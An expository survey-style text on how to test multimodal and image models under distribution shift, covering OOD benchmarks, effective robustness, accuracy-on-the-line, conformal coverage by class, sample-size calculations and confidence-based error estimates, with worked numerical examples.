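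*LAION-C*, a benchmark published in 2025, uses six new distortions that were not expected to appear on the web, each at several strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other images, and another covers it with stickers. The benchmark replaces *ImageNet-C*, an older test whose distortions include blur and compression, which are common in web images. Models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, had serious trouble with the new distortions. People also found them hard, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers in a laboratory comparison, so a low score does not necessarily show a weakness peculiar to the models.

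Artificially distorted images, such as mosaics, are unlikely to overlap with the training data, but users rarely send them. Testers who can't search the training data can build a more realistic test by taking new photos and keeping them private. The training data then can't contain exact copies, though it may contain photos in a similar style. Testing a hosted model means sending the photos to its provider, so each use makes them more likely to end up in later training data.

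### Familiar styles and specialist images

The same pattern appears in MLLMs. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) tested 15 models on 20 datasets without further training. The table gives accuracy on six of the datasets, next to the best earlier result from a method developed for that dataset.

| Dataset | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4 | Random guessing | Best earlier result |
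|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 99.3% | 98.0% | 14.3% | 99.0% |
| DomainNet (345 categories in several styles) | 81.0% | 78.4% | 0.3% | 65.5% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 57.1% | 48.7% | 14.3% | 96.5% |
| NIH-Chest (chest X-rays) | 13.4% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 48.5% | 47.2% | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| DrugOOD, one of four versions (molecules) | 51.9% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 82.1% |

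The paper's text gives somewhat lower DomainNet figures, about 75% for both models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models did well on the first two datasets because their training data included the same styles. They describe the results on medical and molecular images as near random throughout, but the skin lesion results were better than that. A model can also beat random guessing by always naming the most common category, so a tester should also report the score for that strategy.

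The paper considers three explanations for the failures. The model may misinterpret the specialist terms in the prompt. Its visual encoder may not extract the features that matter. The third explanation, which the paper calls "mapping deficiency", is that the model interprets the terms and extracts the features but has not learned which features go with which term.

To test the first explanation, the researchers rewrote the prompts to describe the field, the expertise required and each category. Average accuracy changed by less than 5 points for seven of the ten models. Emu-2 gained 9 points, while GPT-4 and MiniGPT-4 lost more than 20. The losses are hard to interpret because MiniGPT-4 scored 0% on all four two-way molecule tests, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that its answers were unusable rather than wrong. In a separate quiz about the prompts, marked by GPT-4o, Gemini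 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged at least 9 out of 10, while the same answers in shuffled order averaged 3 or less. Both models apparently understood what the prompts asked.

To test the second explanation, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from the image encoders, using labelled medical and molecular images. It did far better than the full models did without such training, so the features contained useful information about the categories.

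The remaining explanation was the mapping from inputs to labels. Consistent with this, accuracy rose considerably when the prompt included a few labelled examples, even from a somewhat different source. The gain was smaller or less reliable when the examples had a different mix of labels from the test data or contained a misleading cue.

The evidence shows that much of the problem arises after the encoder, but not which step causes it. The projector might lose information before it reaches the language model, or the language model might fail to use the information it receives. Labelled examples in a prompt can also help by showing the answer format or the likely mix of answers. If a linear classifier on the encoder's features does well where the full model fails, a developer still has reason to try labelled examples or fine-tuning before replacing the encoder.

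### Letting other models choose the test items

*OODBench* automates most of the work of finding shifted examples, which is slow by hand. Lin and colleagues started from four public collections of everyday and street photos in which people had already labelled the objects. For each labelled object, CLIP and another image–text model, BLIP-2, scored how well the photo matched the object's name. A model flagged the object as OOD if the score was below 0.05 or if another category scored higher. Objects flagged by one model went into a "simple" group and those flagged by both into a "hard" group, and people checked a sample. The resulting benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether a photo contains an object.

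| Model | In-distribution | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

The drops are large, given that guessing scores 50%, but they may not come from a distribution shift. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of fresh examples from P, and both are wrong on 6% of the examples. If a tester keeps only the first model's mistakes, the second model will have an error of 60% on them, even though every example came from P. Selecting the examples that one model gets wrong raises the error of any other model with similar weaknesses. Several models in the benchmark may share weaknesses because they use an image encoder from the CLIP family.

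The ranking rule makes the problem worse because only one category can score highest for a photo. If a photo shows a dog and a frisbee, at least one of them counts as OOD. Lin and colleagues partly intend this, because their definition of OOD includes objects that are not the main subject of a photo. But background objects are common in the photos these models trained on.

They offer statistical evidence that the items are OOD. For 50 open models with published training data, they applied the same selection to photos from COCO, which all 50 had trained on. They then checked whether any training text for a photo mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the models, the share of flagged objects with a mention was at most 5%, allowing for sampling error. The text for those photos therefore usually left the objects out, but the models may still have often seen similar objects described elsewhere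 in their training data. The 50 models also aren't independent evidence, since many are different sizes of the same model.

The argument is circular for closed models because Lin and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as evidence that the items are OOD, then present the same fall as the effect of OOD data. They also let the tested models' results influence the design. They tried one to four scoring models and chose two, partly because most of the tested models were least accurate with that number. The researchers took this to mean that the items were closest to truly OOD data. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the choice of scoring model matters little. However, all four scoring models learn to match images with text and may share the same blind spots.

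*OODBench* is more convincing as a test of whether models miss objects. When the right answer was "yes", GPT-4o gave it 96% of the time on the in-distribution items and 71% on the hard ones, a drop that would matter in a driving system. To measure a shift, a tester could choose items by properties recorded before any model processes them, such as an object's size or the time of day. If a model has to select the items, the tester can apply the same rule to data from P and from Q and compare the two selected sets.

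### Questions that have no answer

New data can also include questions that the image doesn't answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*MMOOC*, 2026) collected more than 41,000 image–question pairs to test whether models refuse such questions without refusing others that only look odd. They call an unanswerable question "out-of-context". Such a question isn't necessarily out-of-distribution, since a model may have trained on many like it.

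A model should refuse to answer five kinds of question. In the first, the image is too unclear. In the second, the question assumes something false, such as "What colour is the man's hat?" when he has none. The other three need spatial, logical or background information that the image lacks. Three further kinds still have an answer. They contain a false but irrelevant premise, combine an answerable part with an unanswerable one, or describe the wrong scene while asking about something visible. Each of the eight kinds comes in yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended form.

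Testing both groups matters because a model that refuses every question would get a perfect refusal rate. For unanswerable questions, the benchmark's score is the average of the refusal rate and a rating of the reasons given, and for answerable ones it is the average of accuracy and a similar rating. The first two columns below are unweighted averages of the published scores over all question kinds and formats. The last column is the refusal rate when the model received the question without its image.

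| Model | Unanswerable | Answerable | Refusals without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 60 | 79 | 92% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57 | 79 | 76% |
| o1 | 52 | 76 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41 | 84 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 41 | 84 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 53 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 58 | 4% |

The Qwen models are best at answering and the Gemma models at refusing, but no model does well at both. Training can improve one ability while weakening the other. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models to refuse more appropriately, all three lost 4 to 5 points on a general benchmark.

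They interpret the high refusal rates without images as a sign that some questions can be recognized as unanswerable from their wording alone, or that some models refuse too readily. But it is sensible to refuse a question about a missing image. It would be more informative to compare refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, both without images. If a model refused the unanswerable ones more often, it must be responding to differences in their wording.

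The lowest scores need checking before anyone draws conclusions about the models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 on yes-or-no questions with a misleading premise but 22 on open-ended ones, where LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older and smaller model, scored 28. The low score might reflect a real weakness, or it might come from how the testers collected or scored the answers. Reading a few dozen responses would probably show which.

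The individual scores are also less precise than you would expect from the benchmark's size. Nearly all the published accuracy and refusal rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 questions per category and format. A rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Question selection is a concern here too. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 filtered the questions, and only those on which all three agreed about whether an answer existed were kept. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen3.5-122B also helped write the questions, and all four models are among the 18 tested. The judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were not used to build the benchmark or tested on it.

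One part of *MMOOC* comes close to a pure change in pairing, much like the bus and tram example, by shuffling questions from three older benchmarks among the images. On shuffled yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o refused 94% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 45% and Qwen3.5-27B 7%. On shuffled open-ended questions from another benchmark, the rates were 86%, 82% and 60%. Yes-or-no questions encourage models to answer even when the question makes no sense for the image, so refusal rates in one format are a poor guide to those in another.

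### Training on a known distribution

Researchers who can train a model themselves can choose P and then test on data outside it. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simple navigation task. A player on a square grid has to reach a treasure without falling into a lake, and the model outputs the moves. A program runs the moves to check whether they work, so there is no doubt about the labels.

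One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps ranging from 3×3 to 6×6 cells and tested it on maps from 7×7 to 10×10. On some of the larger maps, the player and treasure were close together, while on others they were at least six rows or columns apart, which is impossible on a 6×6 map. The study also varied how the prompt presented the map and what reasoning steps the model learned to write before its answer.

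| Map given as | Reasoning steps | Sizes seen in training | Larger maps | Larger maps, distance 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Image | Description in words | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates and description | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Coordinates | Steps of A*, a standard search algorithm | 98% | 89% | 74% |

None of the test maps in the last two columns are of a size used in training, so the TV distance from the fine-tuning maps is 1 in every row. But the accuracy lost on the most distant goals ranges from 12 to 80 points. In-distribution accuracy doesn't predict the loss well either. LatentUM, another group's model that plans from images, scored 99% on the sizes used in training, slightly more than the A* version, but only 4% in the last column.

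Changing the map size also changes the distance, so Neuhaus and colleagues separated the two. They placed the small training maps inside 10×10 grids and tested on grids of the same size with longer distances. The model that wrote coordinates and descriptions fell from 88% to 55%. Training it on every shortest route for each map, instead of one, raised the 55% to 85% without adding new maps.

Longer routes are harder as well as unfamiliar. If a model got each move right 98% of the time, independently, it would complete 90% of five-move routes and 74% of fifteen-move routes, even with no shift in what each move requires. Another experiment helps separate the two causes. The A* version scored 52% on maps of familiar size whose shortest route needs all four directions of movement, a type of map that was rare in training. After fine-tuning on 1,000 new maps of this type, it scored 96% on others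 like them, so most of the original failure came from unfamiliarity. On larger four-direction maps, accuracy rose from 17% to only 55%. The remaining errors could come from difficulty, the change in size, or both.

This design is attractive because researchers control the training data, but they control it only in the final stage, fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the experiment with newer models, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 solved 78% of the large maps with distant goals before any fine-tuning. Those maps are outside the fine-tuning distribution, but the model had evidently already learned something useful for solving them. Fine-tuning on small maps with coordinate reasoning lowered its score to 61%.

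## Scoring the test and comparing models

A tester can score a model's answers on an ID test set and an OOD test set in several ways, and these methods can rank the same models differently. The table shows two invented models that answer questions about street photos.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy | 68% | 74% |
| Shift gap | 12 points | 16 points |
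| OOD accuracy on the worst group (night photos) | 55% | 40% |
| Effective robustness | +8.5 points | −2.8 points |

OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers on the OOD test. It is the natural score for choosing a model if the test has the same mix of inputs as the deployment. It favours model B. The shift gap shows how far an ID result overstates accuracy on the new data. It is a poor way to rank models, because a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the data shift.

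Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups the tester defined beforehand. Model B gets most night photos wrong, so someone who mainly works at night should prefer model A. Effective robustness compares a model's out-of-distribution accuracy with what other models of the same in-distribution accuracy usually reach. Researchers use it to tell whether a training method helps with the shift specifically or just improves the model overall.

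### Measuring effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced the measure after testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Earlier papers often claimed that a method improved robustness because OOD accuracy had gone up. In many cases ID accuracy had gone up too, and that was enough to explain the gain. Their definition is

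effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with ID accuracy x. To find β, a tester fits a line to a set of reference models:

1. Choose an ID and an OOD test set with the same classes.
2. Collect models trained on the same data without any special robustness method, and measure each one's accuracy on both tests.
3. Convert every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.
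4. Fit a straight line that predicts the OOD logit from the ID logit.
5. Read off the line's prediction for the model under test, convert it back to an accuracy and subtract it from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

The line for the invented models above is logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 1. Subtracting 1 from a logit divides the odds by about 2.72. Model A has an ID accuracy of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, so its expected odds on the OOD test are 1.47 to 1, an accuracy of 59.5%. Its actual OOD accuracy is 68%, 8.5 points higher. The line predicts 76.8% for model B, which scores 74%.

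Another problem with the shift gap is that it can differ between models with equal effective robustness. Of two models that fall on the same line, one with 80% ID accuracy loses 20.5 points, while one with 90% loses 13.2.

Effective robustness is less precise than either ID or OOD accuracy, because errors in both affect it. If model A's figures come from 1,000 examples per test, the 95% margin on its OOD accuracy is 2.9 points. The margin on its ID accuracy is 2.5 points, which corresponds to 3.7 points of predicted OOD accuracy at this accuracy level. Model A's effective robustness is therefore 8.5 points, plus or minus 4.7, before including uncertainty about the line itself. Taori and colleagues estimated the line's uncertainty by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples.

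Most of the robustness methods tested had no effect on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more, and more varied, data, but the gains on new photo collections were small. Among the more accurate models, the best results were 2.1 points above the line for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points above it for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below the line.

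A model can also have high effective robustness but low accuracy, as *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) warns. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to pixels. On a test of whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring video frames, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

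### Why models often fall on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to see how widely such lines occur. Instead of the logit, they used the probit, a similar conversion based on the bell curve. The table gives R², the share of the variation in converted OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| ID data | OOD data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
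| ImageNet photos | ImageNetV2, a newly collected version | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | The same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | The same photos with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

For shifts where in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy followed a clear line, changing a model's size, training time or amount of ID data moved it along the line but not off it. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as neural networks.

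Models' accuracy on ImageNet's validation photos (ID) predicts their accuracy on ImageNetV2 (OOD) almost perfectly. The TV bound doesn't imply this, because the TV distance between the two datasets is so large that the bound would allow two models with equal ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracy. The prediction probably works because the models that people actually train make similar mistakes.

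Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ (scaled to length 1) separates them. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds β times a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. (This β is a number, not the reference line.) The new probit is then

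(α/γ) · (old probit) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ.

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term varies between classifiers, but it is usually small in high dimensions. A random direction is then almost at right angles to any direction chosen independently of it, so θ·Δ has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or typically around 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions.

This explanation also suggests when the line should fail. A model pretrained on other data may have learned something about Δ, which could lift it above the line. The line can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. Miller and colleagues tested this with pixel noise. The noise in the last row of the table varies independently from pixel to pixel, unlike the pixel values in real photos. When they used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photos, R² rose from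 0.44 to 0.93.

### When ID accuracy is a poor guide

On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found no usable linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Stronger data augmentation narrowed this spread but didn't remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. One possible cause is that many images come from the same slides, so the test contains far fewer independent cases than images. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-copies of a few photos made OOD accuracy vary more.

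Selecting test data with a model can keep the relationship between ID and out-of-distribution accuracy from following a single straight line. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photos that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ID accuracy than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while scores rose steeply among models with higher ID accuracy, so they had to fit two separate lines.

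ID and OOD accuracy can even move in opposite directions. In the umbrella example, the umbrella cue agrees with the right answer in 95% of ID photos and 30% of OOD photos. Suppose models can read the road surface correctly 85% of the time, but each model follows the umbrellas instead in some random share of photos.

| Share of photos where the model follows the umbrellas | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
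|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 30% |

OOD accuracy falls by 5.5 points for each point of ID accuracy gained, so the model with the best ID score would be the worst one to use.

Wrong labels can contribute to such a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), a sequel of sorts to *Accuracy on the Line*, presents theory and experiments in which label noise, together with "nuisance" features irrelevant to the answer, makes the correlation negative. This plausibly happens because a model that fits every training label has to distinguish the wrongly labelled examples from the rest, and it can use irrelevant features to do so. If those features change once the model is in use, the exceptions it memorised can make it answer ordinary examples wrongly.

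These cases seem to be less common than the lines. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) also reports that ID accuracy strongly predicts OOD accuracy across many tasks. But a tester can't assume that a new pair of datasets will produce a line, and needs to plot several reference models to check. Without a line, effective robustness has no meaningful baseline.

### CLIP and the choice of ID test

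When CLIP appeared in 2021, it had much higher OOD accuracy than ImageNet-trained classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. It differed from them in several ways, including its training images, its use of captions and its contrastive training method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) varied these separately and ruled out captions, the contrastive method and the amount of data as main causes of this advantage. Replacing ImageNet's images with YFCC's Flickr photos, however, changed robustness substantially. The paper concluded that the training distribution explained most of CLIP's advantage, although *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause as an open question.

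If the training data are the cause, the reference line should also be checked. ImageNet photos are in-distribution for the models that define the line, but not for CLIP. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy therefore understates its accuracy on data like its own training data, so the line predicts too low an OOD accuracy for it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) corrects for this by using one ID test for each training distribution and fitting a plane instead of a line. Measured this way, CLIP without fine-tuning had no gain in effective robustness.

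An invented plane shows how the advantage can disappear. Suppose that test 1 comes from a curated photo collection, test 2 from web images, and that all models obey

logit(OOD) = ½ · logit(test 1) + ½ · logit(test 2) − ½.

Suppose also that for models trained on the curated photos, the logit on test 2 is always 1 lower than on test 1. Substituting this gives logit(OOD) = logit(test 1) − 1, the line from the earlier example. A curated-photo model that scores 80% on test 1 then scores 59.5% on both test 2 and the OOD test. A web-trained model that scores 80% on test 1 but 75.4% on test 2 should reach 68% on the OOD test, which is 8.5 points above the line and exactly on the plane.

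The web-trained model is still more accurate on the OOD data, so a user would be right to prefer it. The plane only changes the explanation for that accuracy, which is now familiarity with more kinds of data rather than an unusual ability to cope with unfamiliar data. The correction isn't available for many current MLLMs, because nobody outside the developer knows which ID tests to use. In those cases, testers can report accuracy on each named dataset and leave out effective robustness.

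### Comparing training methods with MMDG-Bench

A different comparison is between training methods, where the researcher trains all the models and so controls the data. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, built a benchmark called MMDG-Bench for methods that are meant to help multimodal models cope with sources of data they never trained on. It covers four kinds of shift:

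- a new kitchen, for recognising actions such as cutting and pouring in video from a head-mounted camera
- a new visual style, where humans, animals or cartoon characters perform the same actions
- a new motor speed, for diagnosing faults from vibration and sound
- a new language and culture, for judging sentiment in English and Chinese video clips.

In the main experiments, the researchers train each method on all sources but one and test it on the one left out. All methods use the same data splits, encoders, optimiser and training budget. The researchers try each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, then pick the best using held-out data from the training sources only. They train each method with its chosen settings on three random seeds and report the average. They trained 7,402 networks in all.

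The baseline is ordinary training, which pools the sources and minimises the average error. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on data from the test source.

| Shift | Ordinary training | Best of eight special methods | Trained on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kitchen (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| New style (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
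| New motor speed | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| New sentiment dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal. That fits the second and fourth rows better than the first and third, where the best method gained 5 and 8 points. No method was best in every row. MBCD led on kitchens but came last on motors, below ordinary training. MOOSA beat ordinary training in all four rows, but with newer transformer encoders it scored about a point lower than ordinary training on both kitchens and styles. A developer therefore couldn't count on any of these methods to help with a new task.

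Adding more varied training data helped more than changing the training method. A second training kitchen raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 8.5 points, while switching to the best method raised it by 5.1. The second kitchen also added more clips, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

The last column helps separate errors caused by the shift from errors caused by the difficulty of the task. For one of the kitchens, ordinary training reached 57.5% without any data from it, and training on that kitchen reached only 60.2%, so most of the errors there probably have little to do with the shift. For one of the motor speeds, the same figures were 42.3% and 99.8%, which suggests that the shift caused most of the errors.

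Dong and colleagues argue that limited tuning can't have produced their main finding, because it handicaps every method equally. But they list no tuned settings for ordinary training and as many as five for some special methods. Ten trials cover five settings much less thoroughly than one, so a longer search might have improved the special methods more. The result still applies to anyone with a similar tuning budget.

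They also tested CLIP without training it on any of the sources. Its largest version scored 91.1% on the human, animal and cartoon actions, far above every special method, but only 33.0% on the kitchens, far below ordinary training. This agrees with the earlier work on CLIP's training data, since cartoons and animals are common on the web and close-ups of hands in a kitchen are presumably less so.

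### Choosing settings on the OOD test

MMDG-Bench forbids choosing settings by their accuracy on the test source, because this inflates the result in two ways.

The first is luck. Suppose a researcher tries 11 settings that all have a true OOD accuracy of 70%, measures each on 1,000 examples, and reports the highest score. Each measurement has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the highest of 11 independent measurements is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the true value. The reported accuracy would therefore be about 72.3%, which is 2.3 points too high. The inflation is somewhat smaller when all 11 models answer the same examples, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

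The second is information that a user wouldn't have. On Camelyon17, some models with 95% ID accuracy also reach 95% at the new hospital, while others are near chance. A researcher who looked at the new hospital's labels could choose one of the good models and report 95%. Retesting on fresh slides from that hospital might confirm the figure. But a user with no labels from a new hospital would have to choose without this information, and could end up with a model whose accuracy there is near 50%.

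To avoid both problems, a tester can choose settings using ID data or a source held out from training. If the user will have some labelled OOD data, the tester can choose settings on one part of it, compute the final score on another, and report the number of labels used to choose the settings.

Picking the best method after the test has a similar effect. In MMDG-Bench's style test, the best special method beat ordinary training by 2.0 points. The accuracy of a single training run typically varied by about 1.4 points from seed to seed, so an average of three runs varies by about 0.8. If all eight special methods were really no better than ordinary training, the best of them would still lead by about 1.2 points on average. There is some evidence of a real difference, though, because SimMMDG and MOOSA took the top two places with all three seeds.

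### Averages that hide failing groups

In the same test, all nine methods were right on 76% to 79% of the animal clips overall, but on only 9% to 16% of the clips of animals drinking. The overall score does not show this weakness. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models confuse drinking with eating.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found a more serious case in conformal prediction, a method meant to make models safer. Instead of one answer, it gives a list of candidate labels long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. In the version that held up best overall, for each labelled calibration image, the tester adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the right one. The threshold is set so that about 90% of these totals are at or below it. For a new image,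 the list contains every label whose running total is at most the threshold.

Coverage is the share of images whose list contains the right label. The 90% guarantee holds on average if the calibration images and new images come from the same distribution. Sharma and Dutta calibrated three contrastive models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on ImageNet photos and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes, about 50 per class.

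| Coverage on sketches | Result for the three models |
|---|---|
| Overall | About 86% |
| Classes with coverage below 90% | 41–44% of classes |
| Classes with coverage below 70% | 10–12% of classes |
| Worst class | 0% |

Overall coverage was only 4 points below its target, but for some classes the list never contained the right label. Chance can't explain the spread, because if every class had a true coverage of 86%, only about one class in 1,000 would fall below 70% in a sample of 50.

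Easy images, where the model's top guess is right, keep the average high. The list nearly always contained the right label for these images, but only 65% to 75% of the time when the top guess was wrong. CLIP's top guess was right on 48% of sketches, so rates of 98% and 75% for the two groups would give an average of 0.48 × 98% + 0.52 × 75% = 86%. A class where the top guess is almost always wrong has few easy images to raise its average.

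ID results barely predicted which classes would fail. Across classes, coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on sketches, but at most 0.19 with any ID measure Sharma and Dutta tried. Setting a separate threshold for each class on ImageNet photos helped with new photos but left the worst class at 0% coverage on sketches. Larger models were more accurate, but 10% to 13% of classes still had coverage below 70%.

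Only labelled sketches made a large difference. Separate thresholds based on them raised the worst class to 75%, or to about 53% with 15 labelled sketches per class (15,000 in all).

Shift isn't the only cause of low coverage, since the worst class already had about 20% coverage on new ImageNet photos with a single threshold. The problem also isn't limited to small classes among many. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and Shi report a method that reached 90% coverage over all patients but 82% for those with few missing measurements.

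A worst-group score is usually too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy figures. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 examples per group. The worst group will typically score about 69%. Sharma and Dutta allow for this by simulating how low the worst class would fall if every class had the target coverage. A tester can also collect new examples from the group that did worst and measure it again, and if the score is still low, the model does perform worse on that group.

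### How many test examples are enough

To tell a model with 80% accuracy from one with 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 examples for each if the two models answer different examples. This assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level that should detect the difference 80% of the time. The formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The first bracket comes from the 5% and 80% requirements, the second is the combined variance of the two models' results, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

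If both models answer the same examples, the tester can compare them one example at a time. Only the examples that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better. Suppose these make up 15% of the test, with only the better model right on 9% and only the other right on 6%. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, then needs about 1,300 examples in total to detect the difference. If they make up only 9% of the test, split 6% to 3%, it needs about 780.

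The paired test needs fewer examples when the two models make mistakes on the same ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, the models would differ on about 34% of examples, and the paired test would need one set of about 2,900 examples, where the unpaired test needs two sets of that size. Models trained on similar data usually get many of the same examples wrong, so pairing nearly always helps. It works just as well for comparing two versions of one model.

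These numbers assume independent examples. With 100 images from each slide, and a correlation of 0.1 between mistakes on the same slide, 3,000 images carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. Adding slides would help far more than adding images per slide. To compare training methods, the researcher also has to train each one several times, because another random seed could reverse the result even with a huge test set.

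## Bounding error on new data with few or no labels

Labelling new data takes time and often requires experts. Several methods therefore estimate or bound a model's error using labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the test distribution. All of them have to assume something about the missing labels.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a model answers "Is anyone on the crossing?" about photos from a new city. Its answers could all be right, but if the correct answers for the same photos were reversed, they would all be wrong. The labelled training photos and the unlabelled new photos are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these data must give the same error estimate in both, and that estimate will be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

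The second world is absurd, but more realistic pairs of worlds cause the same problem. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data unless its assumptions determine how likely each label is for each new input. Their example compares covariate shift with label shift, in which the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same.

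An invented medical example shows how much the two can differ. A model reports a disease whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In the training data, 10% of patients are ill, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Shadows therefore appear on 26% of X-rays, and the model's error is 20%. Later, shadows appear on 50% of X-rays.

| Assumption | Patients now ill | Model's error now |
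|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a shadow indicates illness as often as before | 17% | 36% |
| Label shift: illness causes a shadow as often as before | 50% | 20% |

The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both rows, so the tester needs outside information, such as whether there has been an outbreak, to tell which row applies.

If it is reasonable to assume covariate shift and the training data contain every kind of new input, the tester can reweight the old labelled examples to match the new mix. In the day and night photo collection, daylight photos get a weight of 0.6/0.9 and night photos 0.4/0.1. This gives the correct error, 0.9 × (0.6/0.9) × 5% + 0.1 × (0.4/0.1) × 25% = 13%. With real data, the weights can come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an example a well-calibrated probability s of being new, the weight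 is s/(1 − s). Reweighting cannot help with the scanned documents, because there are no old labelled scans to reweight.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a simple estimate called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). The tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out ID examples below it equals the model's error on them. The estimated error on new data is the share of new examples below the same threshold. If the model's error on P is 7%, the threshold is set so that 7% of held-out examples fall below it. If 15% of new examples then fall below it, the estimated error is 15%.

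In tests on image and text classifiers, Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. ATC fails when a model is confidently wrong. For example, the umbrella model could be just as confident in the hot city, and ATC would then estimate its error at about 5% when the true error is 70%.

A method can also be accurate on average but too optimistic in most cases. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested ATC on many shifts between image datasets. For models trained in ordinary ways, its estimates were off by 6.7 points on average, but it underestimated the true error in 70% of cases. They also found that such estimates became less reliable as the true error grew.

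### Disagreement discrepancy

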